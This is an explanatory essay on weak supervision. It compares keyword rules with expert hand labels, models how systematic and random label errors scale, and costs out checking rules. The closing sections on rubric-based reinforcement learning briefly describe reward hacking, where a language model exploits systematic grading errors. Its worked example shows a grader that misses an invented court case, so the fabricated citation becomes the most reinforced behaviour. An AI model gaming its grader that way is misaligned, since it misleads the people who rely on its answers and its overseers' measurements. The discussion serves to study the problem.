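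Language models that already know the subject are different. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained models on a mixture of correct labels and labels from a much smaller model, which they assumed to cost a tenth as much. For Llama-3 8B, averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, the best use of the money changed with the budget:

| Budget, in correct labels | Best use |
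|---|---|
| Up to 64 | weak labels only |
| 256 to 512 | mostly weak labels, some correct ones |
| 1,024 or more | correct labels only |

Mallen and Belrose then tried larger models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Using 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B had learned, but it brought out most of what Llama-3 70B had learned. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, and they found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying. They caution that GPT-4o mini's earlier training may have made these questions especially easy for it.

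The labels in that experiment only had to show the model what the task was, because it had already learned the answers. An expert's labels often contain information the model cannot have learned, such as how one firm's lawyers treat a doubtful clause or which of 77 departments handles a query, and ten examples are too few to teach any model 77 categories.

Newer models may have more specialist knowledge before training begins, in which case it should take fewer hand labels to beat keyword rules than it did in 2025. But a stronger model can also apply written descriptions that a keyword search can't, as the reworded instructions to BiomedCLIP suggest, and that would make an expert's written knowledge worth more labels again.

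## What happens to rule errors as the data grow

A set of rules makes mistakes in proportion to the number of documents it labels. If a collection has N documents and the rules have coverage c and precision p, then

wrong labels = N × c × (1 − p)

In the ten-hour example, the rules produce 100,000 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 9,000 wrong labels. With one million similar documents, they produce 90,000. Correct labels also grow tenfold, from 51,000 to 510,000, so 15% of the labels are wrong at either size.

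The formula also shows what an expert gains by revising her rules. When Zhang and colleagues made their chemical rules stricter, wrong labels fell from about 38,700 to 30,000 per 100,000 examples, and correct ones rose from about 47,300 to 51,000.

How much harm a constant 15% does depends on which documents have the wrong labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors are unrelated to a document's content, while systematic errors recur on every document of a certain kind, as with Rule 1's mistake about clauses that let the consumer cancel at any time.

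Suppose that 15% of the clauses the rules label are consumer clauses of this sort, all of them fair. Rules with a precision of 85% could be wrong on a random 15% of every kind of clause. They could also be right on everything else and wrong on every consumer clause. Now take a very simple end model that counts the labels it has seen for each kind of clause, starting with one imaginary example of "fair" and one of "unfair". The table shows the average probability that it gives to the correct answer, "fair", for a consumer clause:

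| Documents in the collection | Consumer clauses labeled | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 79% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 84% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 85% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 85% | 0.001% |

With random errors, the model is almost always right. Even with nine clauses, wrong labels outnumber correct ones in only about one sample in 180, and with 90 clauses this almost never happens. With systematic errors, the model gets every consumer clause wrong, and more data only increases its confidence in the wrong answer. It gets 85% of clauses like these right whether it is trained on a hundred documents or a million.

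A precision of 85% can therefore hide a kind of document on which the rules are always wrong. The same problem affects numerical data collected from scientific papers. According to *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), correct values from independent sources outnumber a single misprint, but when a unit is misread the same way in every paper, the wrong values can outnumber the correct ones. No purely statistical test can then identify the errors, so someone has to bring in outside knowledge, such as physics or a record of where each value came from. For contracts, a lawyer would provide this knowledge by reading some of the consumer clauses.

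### The part of the error that stays

Xu and colleagues put both kinds of error into one formula. With h hand labels and w weak labels, the end model's error is

error = α / (h + λw)^β + δ / (1 + γh)^ρ + ε

The first term is the error from having too few examples. Both kinds of label reduce it, with each weak label counting as a fraction λ of a hand label. The second term is the labeler's systematic error, which only hand labels reduce, at a rate that depends on γ and ρ. As before, ε is the error that no model can avoid.

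If all the errors are random and the two classes are equally common, λ depends only on the error rate η:

λ = 1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

At an error rate of 15%, λ is about 0.39, so the 60,000 weak labels in the ten-hour example would be equivalent to about 23,400 hand labels, a very large gain from five hours of rule writing.

Systematic errors change the results. The next table shows the errors above the unavoidable ε for α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, as in the earlier crossover example, with λ = 0.39 and no hand labels.

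| Weak labels | Error from too few examples | Systematic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.165 |
| 6,000 | 0.021 | 0.100 | 0.121 |
| 60,000 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 600,000 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

Going from 60,000 to 600,000 weak labels reduces the total by less than 0.005.

When Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to their medical images, including the systematic term improved the fit in all four setups. Extra terms nearly always improve a fit, though, and some of the estimates are implausible. One put λ, the worth of a weak label in hand labels, at 3.8, although it cannot exceed 1 in their theory. The formula is more useful for showing the general pattern than for predicting the error of a particular project.

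Their measurements show the same pattern more directly. On the tissue patches, adding 1,000 weak labels to 5,000 hand labels lowered AUC by 1.6 points, adding 5,000 lowered it by 3.3, and adding 50,000 lowered it by 9.6. Every example had the same weight in training, so in the last case the hand labels made up only 9% of the total. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels recovered 11 to 13 points on the skin lesions with 1,000 hand labels, but they did not move the crossover point.

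### When rules outvote each other

Advocates of rules reply that a project's other rules will outvote one that makes a mistake. This works well if the rules' mistakes are unrelated. If three such rules label a clause and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five rules that rises to 94.2%. But if only one rule matches a clause, no other rule can outvote it.

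The reply fails if the rules share a mistaken assumption. In the clause "You may terminate your account at any time, without prior notice", Rule 1 matches "at any time", and Rule 2 matches "terminate" and "without prior notice". Both label the clause unfair because both assume that the provider is ending the contract. Majority vote counts these as two independent votes. If the expert adds a rule that labels clauses beginning with "You may" as fair, the clause is still labeled unfair, by two votes to one.

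A label model that estimates accuracy from agreement can do even worse. Suppose rules A and B always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time, while rule C makes unrelated mistakes and is right 90% of the time. A and B agree on 100% of the examples, and each agrees with C on 74%. If the label model assumes that all three err independently, the only accuracies above 50% that fit these figures are 100% for A, 100% for B and 74% for C. The model then always follows A and B and ignores C, so 20% of its labels are wrong, compared with 10% if it had followed C alone.

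Ratner and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their method lets the expert declare how her rules depend on each other. Two rules may be similar or exclude each other, or one may reinforce the other or fix its mistakes. The "You may" rule is a fixing rule, since it is meant to apply where Rule 1 goes wrong. Once the expert has declared this, the label model can learn to favor that rule over Rule 1, but she has to notice the shared mistake first.

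Rule writers can easily create shared mistakes without noticing. According to *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019), common causes include several rules examining the same piece of the input or looking up facts in the same database. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes developers who ran into serious trouble because of correlations between rules that they had not noticed, and it proposes a method that finds such correlations from the rules' outputs alone. In a test on finding chemicals that cause diseases, its researchers added correlated rules that gave random answers. With the method, the label model accounted for the correlation among the random rules, and they no longer outvoted the real ones.

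Automatic detection of dependencies can show that two rules agree more often than their accuracy explains, but it can't catch a mistake shared by every rule that matches consumer clauses, because there is no disagreement to reveal it. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) found in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that declaring too many dependencies can also cause substantial errors, even when the declared structure looks sensible. They also note that projects in the field frequently ignore dependencies altogether.

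### What the end model can undo

Advocates also reply that the end model generalizes past the rules. It can if it trains on enough similar documents with correct labels. Suppose that, besides the 9,000 mislabeled consumer clauses, other rules correctly label 20,000 clauses beginning with "You may" as fair. A model that relies mainly on those two words will classify most consumer clauses as fair, including many that the rules mislabeled.

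A more flexible model may learn that the training data always labels "You may" combined with "at any time" as unfair. A larger collection gives it more examples of that combination, so it learns the mistake more exactly. The conditions of Ratner and colleagues' theorem rule this case out.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that end models correct few systematic errors. On the tissue patches, the six models trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels did little better than BiomedCLIP, which had an AUC of about 84. But BiomedCLIP was the only labeler, so there were no conflicting labels from a second source. Filling a gap, as the end model did with the Snorkel sentence about magnesium, is easier than reversing a label that appears thousands of times in the training data.

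### Random and real errors compared

Researchers can measure the difference by taking data with known correct answers and training one model on labels with real errors and another on labels with random errors at the same rate.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, a year before *Weaker Than You Think*. They trained BERT, a language model, on English news articles and film reviews with randomly changed labels. They also used news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa, two African languages, that were labelled by rules. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals.

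| Data | Source of errors | Labels that are wrong | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | random | 40% | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| English news | random | 70% | 94.4 | 85.5 |
| English film reviews | random | 40% | 94.0 | 85.9 |
| Yorùbá headlines | rules | 33% | 74.5 | 64.7 |
| Hausa headlines | rules | 50% | 83.6 | 47.0 |

The model fitted randomly wrong labels more slowly than correct ones, so they had little effect early in training, but it fitted wrong labels produced by rules about as fast as correct ones. Four established methods for handling wrong labels improved accuracy by less than 1.5 points on the rule-labeled headlines.

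The comparison is suggestive but biased against rules. The English news collection has 108,000 training examples and the Hausa one has 2,045, and their languages and error rates differ. The Hausa rules were also unusually bad, and most of the headlines they labeled "Nigeria" belonged to other topics.

*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) removed most of these differences by using the same 5,885 English news sentences throughout. The task was to find names of people, places and organizations. The study paired each real set of faulty labels with a simulated set that copied how often each type of name became another type, but chose the affected words at random. The error rates in the table are 100 minus the labels' own F1 score. With correct labels, the model scored 94.0.

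| Source of labels | Real error rate | Simulated error rate | F1 with real errors | F1 with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotators | 5.5 | 5.9 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers | 36.6 | 41.3 | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against databases | 31.3 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| 16 rules and similar sources | 40.4 | 41.2 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 62.6 | 68.6 |

Real errors usually did more harm than simulated ones, but the labels from rules were the exception. One possible reason is that the 16 sources shared fewer mistakes because they were quite varied. They included lists of first names, hand-written patterns and models trained on other texts. Labels from database matching, which is also a kind of rule, did more harm than their simulated version even though fewer of them were wrong.

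The experiment also casts doubt on stopping training early to keep the model from learning the mistakes. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the model began memorizing real errors immediately. For the rule-made labels, stopping at the best possible moment raised F1 only from 65.9 to 67.0. Training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised it to 81.1, although a real project would first have to find those sentences.

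In Xu and colleagues' version of the test, the wrong labels came from BiomedCLIP. The ranges cover models that also had between 10 and 1,000 hand labels (50 to 1,000 for the X-rays), and the scores are AUC:

| Task | Error rate | BiomedCLIP's errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue patches | 27.2% | 84.1 to 85.4 | 93.8 to 95.8 |
| Eight skin lesion diagnoses | 20.5% | 59.2 to 73.8 | 78.2 to 81.3 |
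| Fifteen chest X-ray labels | 28.3% | 61.9 to 62.7 | 57.5 to 60.0 |

On the tissue patches, 50,000 labels with random errors plus ten hand labels gave a score of 94.6, slightly better than 1,000 hand labels alone.

On the X-rays, random errors were worse than BiomedCLIP's because most of the conditions are rare. Suppose a condition appears in 2% of 10,000 X-rays. Changing 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 143 of the 200 true cases marked but adds about 2,770 false ones, so only about one in twenty marked X-rays shows the condition. BiomedCLIP only judged X-rays normal or abnormal, but that at least helped pick out the right patients. Random errors can therefore be more damaging than systematic ones for rare classes. The error rates on the skin lesions and X-rays are only roughly comparable, because one general judgment had to stand in for eight or fifteen separate labels.

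These results are a reason to distrust repair methods tested only on random errors. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a large collection of texts with real labeling errors, well-established repair methods worked very well on simulated errors but failed on the real ones.

### Precision matters more than coverage

If wrong labels persist as the data grow, an expert should probably prefer a strict rule to a broad one. Karamanolakis and colleagues tested this before building INTERVAL. They took expert-written rules for six datasets and drew random subsets containing 1% to 100% of the rules. They combined the rules in each subset with five label models and trained three types of end model, repeating each setup ten times, for more than 1,000 configurations per dataset.

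They then looked for the weights that best predicted the end model's F1 score from the combined rules' precision and coverage:

predicted F1 = coverage^(1 − v) × precision^v

Here v is the weight on precision, and all the quantities run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Weight on precision | Weight on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages (spam) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| YouTube comments (spam) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
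| Yelp reviews | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| TREC questions | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| AG News | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Precision had the larger weight on every dataset, though only slightly on AG News. Suppose the expert in the ten-hour example tightens her rules until coverage falls from 60% to 40% and precision rises from 85% to 95%. The predicted score stays at about 79 with the Yelp weights but falls from 72 to 64 with the AG News weights. In 100,000 documents, tightening reduces wrong labels from 9,000 to 2,000 and correct ones from 51,000 to 38,000.

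The rules' own F1 score was a poor predictor of the end model's score. On the YouTube comments, some sets of rules with an F1 below 20 trained end models that scored above 80. A set of rules that abstains on most documents has a low F1, but its few labels may nearly all be correct. Karamanolakis and colleagues suggest that once the rules cover more than half the documents, the expert should concentrate on precision.

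The size of the collections was not varied, so the weights do not show directly what happens as data grow. The error formula suggests that precision should matter even more in a large collection. Rules that cover 40% of a million documents still produce 400,000 labels, so a bigger collection can make up for low coverage, but not for low precision. If the rules abstain on an entire kind of document, though, adding more documents of that kind will not produce any labels for it.

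### Hand labels can be systematically wrong too

The ten-hour example has so far assumed that the expert's hand labels are all correct. If she works from a mistaken guideline, she will repeat its mistake just as a rule does. Suppose she believes that any clause with "at any time" is unfair. Consumer clauses make up 9,000 of the 100,000 documents, so a random sample of 600 would include about 54 of them, and she would mislabel them all. If she labeled for a hundred hours instead of ten, she would produce about 540 wrong labels, and the model would learn the same mistake. A second labeler would help only if he worked from a different guideline.

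This can matter in practice. In the news experiment, only about 5.5% of the expert annotators' labels were wrong, yet the model scored 4.2 points lower than with correct labels, whereas simulated errors at nearly the same rate lowered the score by 0.3 points. The correct labels come from a later revision of the same collection, so some of the loss may reflect a change in labeling conventions. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) examined errors based on real disagreements among human annotators. These errors also lowered accuracy, and the repair methods that helped somewhat with rule errors brought no significant gains. Agro and Aldarmaki suspect that some of the disputed examples have no single correct answer.

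A person who reads each clause may notice when the guideline gives an absurd result, but a rule applies the same condition to every clause. A language model trained with rewards can also learn to exploit a systematic error in the grading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) likens such errors to noise only when the model cannot exploit them.

Rules are easier to repair, though. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, recommends working on systematic errors first because they have a single cause, so one fix removes many of them. But the expert can add an exception for consumer clauses only after she discovers that the rule is wrong.

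## What it costs to check the rules

To find out whether the rules in the ten-hour example are right 85% of the time, the expert needs a *check sample*, a set of documents that the rules have labeled and that she then labels by hand. Her five remaining hours are enough to label 300 documents at a minute each. If a proper check takes much longer than that, it uses up the time the rules saved.

### How many examples a check needs

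Suppose she checks n randomly chosen weak labels and a share p of them turn out to be correct. The true precision then lies, with 95% confidence, within a margin e of p, where

e = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives the number of examples needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a precision of 85% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196.

| Checked examples | Hours at a minute each | Margin at 85% precision |
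|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 13 points |
| 100 | 1.7 | 7 points |
| 196 | 3.3 | 5 points |
| 300 | 5 | 4 points |
| 1,225 | 20 | 2 points |

Her 300 examples therefore give the overall precision to within about 4 percentage points. The size of the collection makes almost no difference to this margin, so 300 would be enough for 600,000 weak labels as well as for 60,000. Like writing rules, checking them takes less expert time per label as the data grow.

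Checking each rule separately takes much longer. If she divides the 300 examples among ten rules, each gets 30, and a rule that scores 85% on its 30 might have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 98%. Measuring every rule to within 5 points would take 1,960 examples, or about 33 hours. That is more than three hours per rule, compared with the half hour it takes to write one.

The total is somewhat lower if the rules overlap, because a document that two rules match counts toward both. The expert may also only need to decide whether to keep a rule, which can take far fewer examples. A rule that gets 10 of 20 wrong is almost certainly right less than three-quarters of the time, and she can drop or rewrite it. A rule that gets all 20 right probably has a precision of at least 86%. Checking 20 examples for each of ten rules takes 3 hours 20 minutes, though rules with results between these two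 will need more examples.

Large companies have the same problem with far more rules. Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules*, describe Chimera, a system at Walmart's research arm that sorts incoming products into more than 5,000 types. In March 2014 it had 20,459 rules, and the business required a precision of at least 92%. Estimating one rule's precision to within 5 percentage points at that level takes about 113 examples. Checking every rule this way would take about 2.3 million examples, unless the rules overlapped a great deal. The system had only 852,000 labeled products to train on. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues call the cost of a separate sample for each rule prohibitive.

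They describe two methods that take less work and are satisfied with neither. The first tests all the rules on a single labeled sample. This works for rules that match many products, but the sample may contain no products that match a rule about Christmas trees. The second estimates the precision of a whole group of rules without measuring each one. Walmart did this with about 100,000 rules that a program had generated from labeled products. The estimates were 95% for the program's higher-confidence rules and 92% for the rest, so Walmart put both groups into use. But a group average can hide very bad rules. If a tenth of the labels came from rules that are right only 20% of the time and all the other labels were correct, the group's precision would still be 92%.

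Rules may also need repeated checking. New vendors describe their products in new words, and a type such as "pants" may split into "work pants" and "jeans", which makes the old rules for it useless. Chimera's operators therefore check a sample from each batch of results. An expert who labels a fixed collection once can avoid the repeated checks, but she has to check again if she applies her rules to new contracts.

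### What a random sample can miss

A small sample is usually enough to reveal a common mistake. In the earlier example, Rule 1's error about consumers who cancel "at any time" affected 15% of the documents that the rules labeled. A random sample of 20 of those documents has a 96% chance of including at least one with the error, and a sample of 300 would include about 45, enough to make the pattern clear.

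Rare mistakes are another matter. If a fault affects 0.1% of the labeled documents, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

She would miss the fault about 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, she would need to check about 3,000 documents, which would take 50 hours. Even then, she might mistake a single case for a random slip.

The number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the collection, so this fault produces 60 among 60,000 and 600 among 600,000. Sixty may be harmless if spread across common clauses. But if one clause in 300 is an arbitration clause, a collection of 100,000 contains about 333 of them, and 60 wrong labels would affect 18% of those.

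What if she finds no errors at all? The margin formula gives zero in that case, which is plainly wrong. The useful question is how high the error rate f could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, to a close approximation,

f ≈ 3 / n

If an expert checks 300 labels and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the labels are wrong. That still allows up to 600 wrong labels among 60,000. Checking 30 labels and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 10%.

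If a tenth of the weak labels are "unfair", a random sample of 300 includes only about 30 of them, and the margin of error for those is about 13 points. A lawyer who cares mainly about unfair clauses should check the "unfair" labels separately.

### Choosing what to check

She does not have to choose her check sample at random. Each of the common alternatives finds some mistakes more cheaply and is blind to others:

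| What she checks | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | Common mistakes, and the overall precision | Rare mistakes |
| Documents on which rules disagree | Many errors per hour | Mistakes that all the matching rules share, and documents that only one rule matches |
| The rules with the highest coverage | Mistakes that spoil the most labels | Bad rules that match few documents |
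| Rare or costly groups, such as arbitration clauses | Mistakes that matter out of proportion to their number | Mistakes in groups that she did not think of |

None of these samples includes the 40,000 documents that no rule matched, so they cannot show what the rules overlooked.

Disagreement is the most popular guide for choosing which examples the expert should check. In *Active WeaSuL* (2021), the expert writes rules and then labels a few examples on which the label model is most likely to be wrong. Her labels change how the label model combines the rules. In experiments with budgets of up to about 60 hand labels, this did better than rules alone or active learning alone. At a minute each, 60 labels take an hour, which is encouraging for an expert with very little time. *DALL* (2026), a labeling system, similarly sends the expert the documents on which the model is least confident and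 the rules disagree most.

This approach can miss clauses on which the rules agree but are wrong, as Rules 1 and 2 were about consumers who may end their own contracts. Such a clause would reach the expert only if a third rule disagreed. Ito, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistency-driven approach for human-in-the-loop entity matching*, describe the same difficulty in matching database records. Systems usually ask a person only when the model is unsure, so they miss the "unknown-unknown" cases, which the model gets wrong with confidence.

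Checking disagreements also gives no estimate of precision, because the sample is deliberately full of hard cases. Mixing the two kinds of sample solves this with little extra checking. Suppose the rules disagree on 10% of the documents they label, and that half of the labels on those documents and 11% of the other labels are wrong, for an overall error rate of about 15%.

| How she spends 300 checks | Errors she can expect to find | Estimate of overall precision |
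|---|---|---|
| All at random | 45 | within 4 points |
| All where rules disagree | 150 | none |
| 100 where rules disagree, 200 elsewhere | 72 | within 4 points |

In the mixed sample, she measures the two groups separately and weights them by size, which gives an overall precision of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 89%, or about 85%. She finds 60% more errors than with a random sample and loses no accuracy. But the disagreements account for only 3,000 of the 9,000 wrong labels, so checking only them would miss most of the errors.

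The same method works for rare groups. A random sample of 300 would include about three documents from a group that makes up 1% of the labeled documents, but she can sample 50 from that group and reduce their weight afterward.

Suganthan G.C. and colleagues suggest starting with the rules that match the most items. They also suggest tracking the unchecked rules and alerting an analyst when one begins to match many items. If three of the ten rules in the example supplied 70% of the weak labels, checking 100 labels from each would take five hours and give each rule's precision to within about 7 percentage points. About 18,000 labels from the other seven rules would remain unchecked. That risk seems reasonable if those smaller rules cover ordinary clauses, but not if the expert wrote them to catch rare kinds.

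### Estimating accuracy without labels

The label model offers a cheaper check, because it can estimate each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. For two equally common classes, let a be twice a rule's accuracy minus 1, so that a coin flip has a = 0 and a perfect rule has a = 1. Let g be the same quantity for the share of documents on which two rules agree. If three rules A, B and C make unrelated mistakes, then

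a(A) = √( g(AB) × g(AC) / g(BC) )

The earlier rules agreed on 74%, 66% and 62% of the examples, so g is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a(A) = √0.64 = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%.

The method fails when rules share mistakes. The label model estimated that two identical rules, A and B, were 100% accurate, but they were right only 80% of the time. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case, with five identical rules that are 50% accurate and five independent rules that are 99% accurate. A label model that assumes all the rules are independent would estimate the identical rules' accuracy at 100% and the others' at 50%. Checking twenty examples by hand would reveal the error, since the identical rules would get about ten of them wrong.

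A fourth rule can sometimes reveal the problem. Comparing A, B and the independent rule C gave an estimate of 100% for rule A, but if there is also an independent rule D, comparing A, C and D gives A's true accuracy of 80%. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes comparing the estimates from such groups of three. In its experiments, the errors had little correlation when the groups gave consistent answers and a strong correlation when they did not.

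This test takes no extra expert time, and an expert with at least four overlapping rules should probably run it. It fails if all the rules use the same mistaken definition of "at any time", because the formula then measures how well each rule matches that definition.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how much the shared mistakes cost. They compared a label model that learns the rules' accuracies from agreement with one that learns them from hand labels. With m rules and n hand labels, the hand-labeled version's excess error is at most about

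m / 2n + B

where B is the error from combining the rules as if they were independent, which both versions suffer. Ten rules and 300 hand labels make the first term about 0.017, and it shrinks toward zero with more labels. The version without hand labels has an extra term proportional to d / m, where d is the number of dependencies between rules that the model ignores. No amount of unlabeled data removes it.

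They also found a partial remedy. The label model estimates a rule's accuracy from every pair of other rules (36 pairs for ten rules) instead of just one, and takes the median estimate, so a few misleading pairs do little harm. This works only if most of the pairs are sound.

To test this on real data, they applied simple rules that looked for positive and negative words to 40,000 film reviews. The table shows the F1 score of the resulting labels. The version without hand labels, which used all 40,000 reviews and the median correction, scored 68.1.

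| Hand labels | Accuracies learned from the hand labels | Both sources combined |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

About 120 hand-labeled reviews were more useful than 40,000 unlabeled ones, and with 80 or more, combining the two sources beat using either alone. Two hours of checking can therefore improve on agreement alone, but the gains are small. Even with correct labels for all 40,000 reviews, the score reached only 71.8, because better weights cannot make up for rules that miss most of what a review says. An expert who has already labeled 200 examples to set the weights would gain very little from labeling 200 more.

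### Checking or training

The hand-labeled examples used to check the rules could instead be used to train the model directly. Zhu and colleagues raised this objection about the hand labels that researchers use to choose a model's settings, and it applies equally to a check sample. A sample of three hundred labels is larger than the crossover point on four of the six older tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, so on tasks like those it could train a model at least as good as the one trained on the rules.

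The usual reply is that using the same example for both training and checking biases the estimate. A model may memorize its training examples and score nearly 100% on them while doing much worse on new documents.

Research projects can avoid the conflict because they have extra labels. On the contract task, Zhang and colleagues used up to 200 hand-labeled clauses to decide when to stop training on weak labels, and then trained further on the same clauses. That did not bias their results, because they tested the final model on 2,057 other clauses, which would take an expert about 34 hours to label at a minute each.

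The reply is weaker than it sounds, though, because she can measure the precision of her rules and then add the checked examples to the training data. The estimate remains valid, since the rules have not changed. The trained model does need a separate test, but so does a model trained entirely on hand labels. That test takes the same amount of her time under both methods, so it doesn't affect the break-even comparison. Cross-validation can reduce that time further. She divides the hand labels into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. This takes more computing time but none of hers.

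Once an expert uses her checked examples to repair the rules, they become a development set, and she can no longer use them to measure the rules' precision. Suppose she finds 45 errors in 300 examples, of which 25 are consumer clauses and 20 have nothing in common. She writes exceptions that correct all 45, so the rules are now right on the whole sample. On new documents, the exception for consumer clauses will keep working, but the other 20 may match almost nothing, so the true precision is nearer 93%. Measuring the repaired rules to within 4 points would take about 150 fresh examples, or another two and a half hours.

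Chimera's operators solve the problem by continually drawing new samples. Crowd workers judge whether each product in a sample has an acceptable type, analysts examine the ones that fail, and the corrected labels go into the training data. The next sample comes from a new batch of products. An expert with 60,000 weak labels can do the same on a small scale, because she has plenty of documents to sample from and is limited only by her time.

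Checked examples are not ideal training data, because at 85% precision most of them only confirm a weak label. Labels for documents where the rules disagree or no rule matches should be more useful.

### Dividing the ten hours

These considerations suggest writing fewer than ten rules and using most of the hand labels twice. The figures below are again invented, on the assumption that the first six rules catch the most obvious clues and together cover 50% of the documents.

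| Task | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label a development set | 30 | 30 hand labels, later used for training |
| Write six rules | 180 | 50,000 weak labels |
| Check weak labels, a third of them where rules disagree | 90 | precision to within about 7 points, and 90 hand labels for training |
| Repair the rules | 30 | fewer systematic errors |
| Label documents that no rule matches or on which rules still disagree | 170 | 170 hand labels for training |
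| Label random documents from the whole collection | 100 | a test of the final model, kept out of training |

The final model trains on 290 hand labels and the 50,000 weak labels. If the expert had written no rules and kept the same 100 test documents, she would have had 500 hand labels for training. The rules therefore have to help the model at least as much as the 210 hand labels she could have made in the 180 minutes she spent writing rules and the 30 minutes she spent repairing them. The first check takes little extra expert time because its labels also go into training, although they are somewhat less useful there than labels for documents she could have chosen freely.

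Rules could not replace 210 hand labels on the older tasks where fewer than 200 labels were enough to match the rules. They might on a task like the unfair contract clauses, where hand labels never did as well as the law student's rules.

She can start without knowing which kind of task she has. By the end of the first check she has spent five hours. If the rules are poor, she can abandon them, label 200 more documents for training and 100 for the test, and finish with 320 hand labels to train on instead of 500.

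## Written criteria in language model training

The rules in the ten-hour plan are keyword searches, so the expert spends much of her writing time finding phrases that a program can match. With a language model, she can skip that step. She can write "a clause is unfair if it lets the provider end the contract without notice", and the model can apply that sentence to "we may close your account whenever we see fit", a clause on which all three keyword rules would abstain. BiomedCLIP labeled skin lesions from written descriptions in much the same way.

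A model can use written criteria to label documents, producing weak labels as any other rule would. It can also use them to grade another model's answers during training. Grading matters most for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where many answers are acceptable and nobody can list a single correct one in advance.

### From principles to rubrics

The usual way to train a language model on open-ended tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison is a kind of hand label, because it covers only the answers a person looked at. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) object that the reward model's score is a single number that doesn't explain why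 an answer did well.

The use of written criteria instead of hand labels can be traced to *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. It used a fixed list of principles in ordinary language to guide a model's feedback on answers. In 2024, Mu and colleagues' *Rule Based Rewards* built short written rules directly into the reward, mainly for safety. More recent work often gives each prompt its own rubric, a list of written criteria that a model uses to grade answers to that prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) is an early example.

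### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a consumer writes, "My gym's contract lets the gym close my account at any time without notice. Is that fair?" An expert could write the four criteria below, each weighted by importance. The last has a negative weight because it describes a fault. The rubric and the three answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
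| Says that the clause is probably unfair | 5 | met | met | not met |
| Points out that the gym gives no notice | 2 | met | met | not met |
| Adds that the law does not cover terms the consumer negotiated herself | 3 | not met | met | not met |
| Cites a court case that does not exist | −5 | not met | met | not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

A grader, usually another language model, judges each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for the reward:

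R = [ Σ w × g (criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (criteria with w < 0) ] / Σ |w|

Answer A earns 5 + 2 points for what it contains and 5 for avoiding the fault, a total of 12 out of 15. Answer C consists only of "It depends on your contract" but still earns a third of the points, because it also avoids the fault. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, subtracts the penalties from the positive points and divides by the positive weights alone. This gives the three answers scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0. Two projects that use the same rubric with different formulas can therefore train toward somewhat different behavior.

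The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and the training method makes the better ones more likely. In a widely used method called GRPO, the size of the push for answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where rᵢ is its reward. For the three answers this gives +1.02, +0.34 and −1.36, so the model moves toward answers like A. If the grader fails to notice that the court case is invented, answer B earns a perfect 1.00 and the three values become +0.32, +1.03 and −1.35. One missed fault is enough to make the invented case the behavior that training reinforces most.

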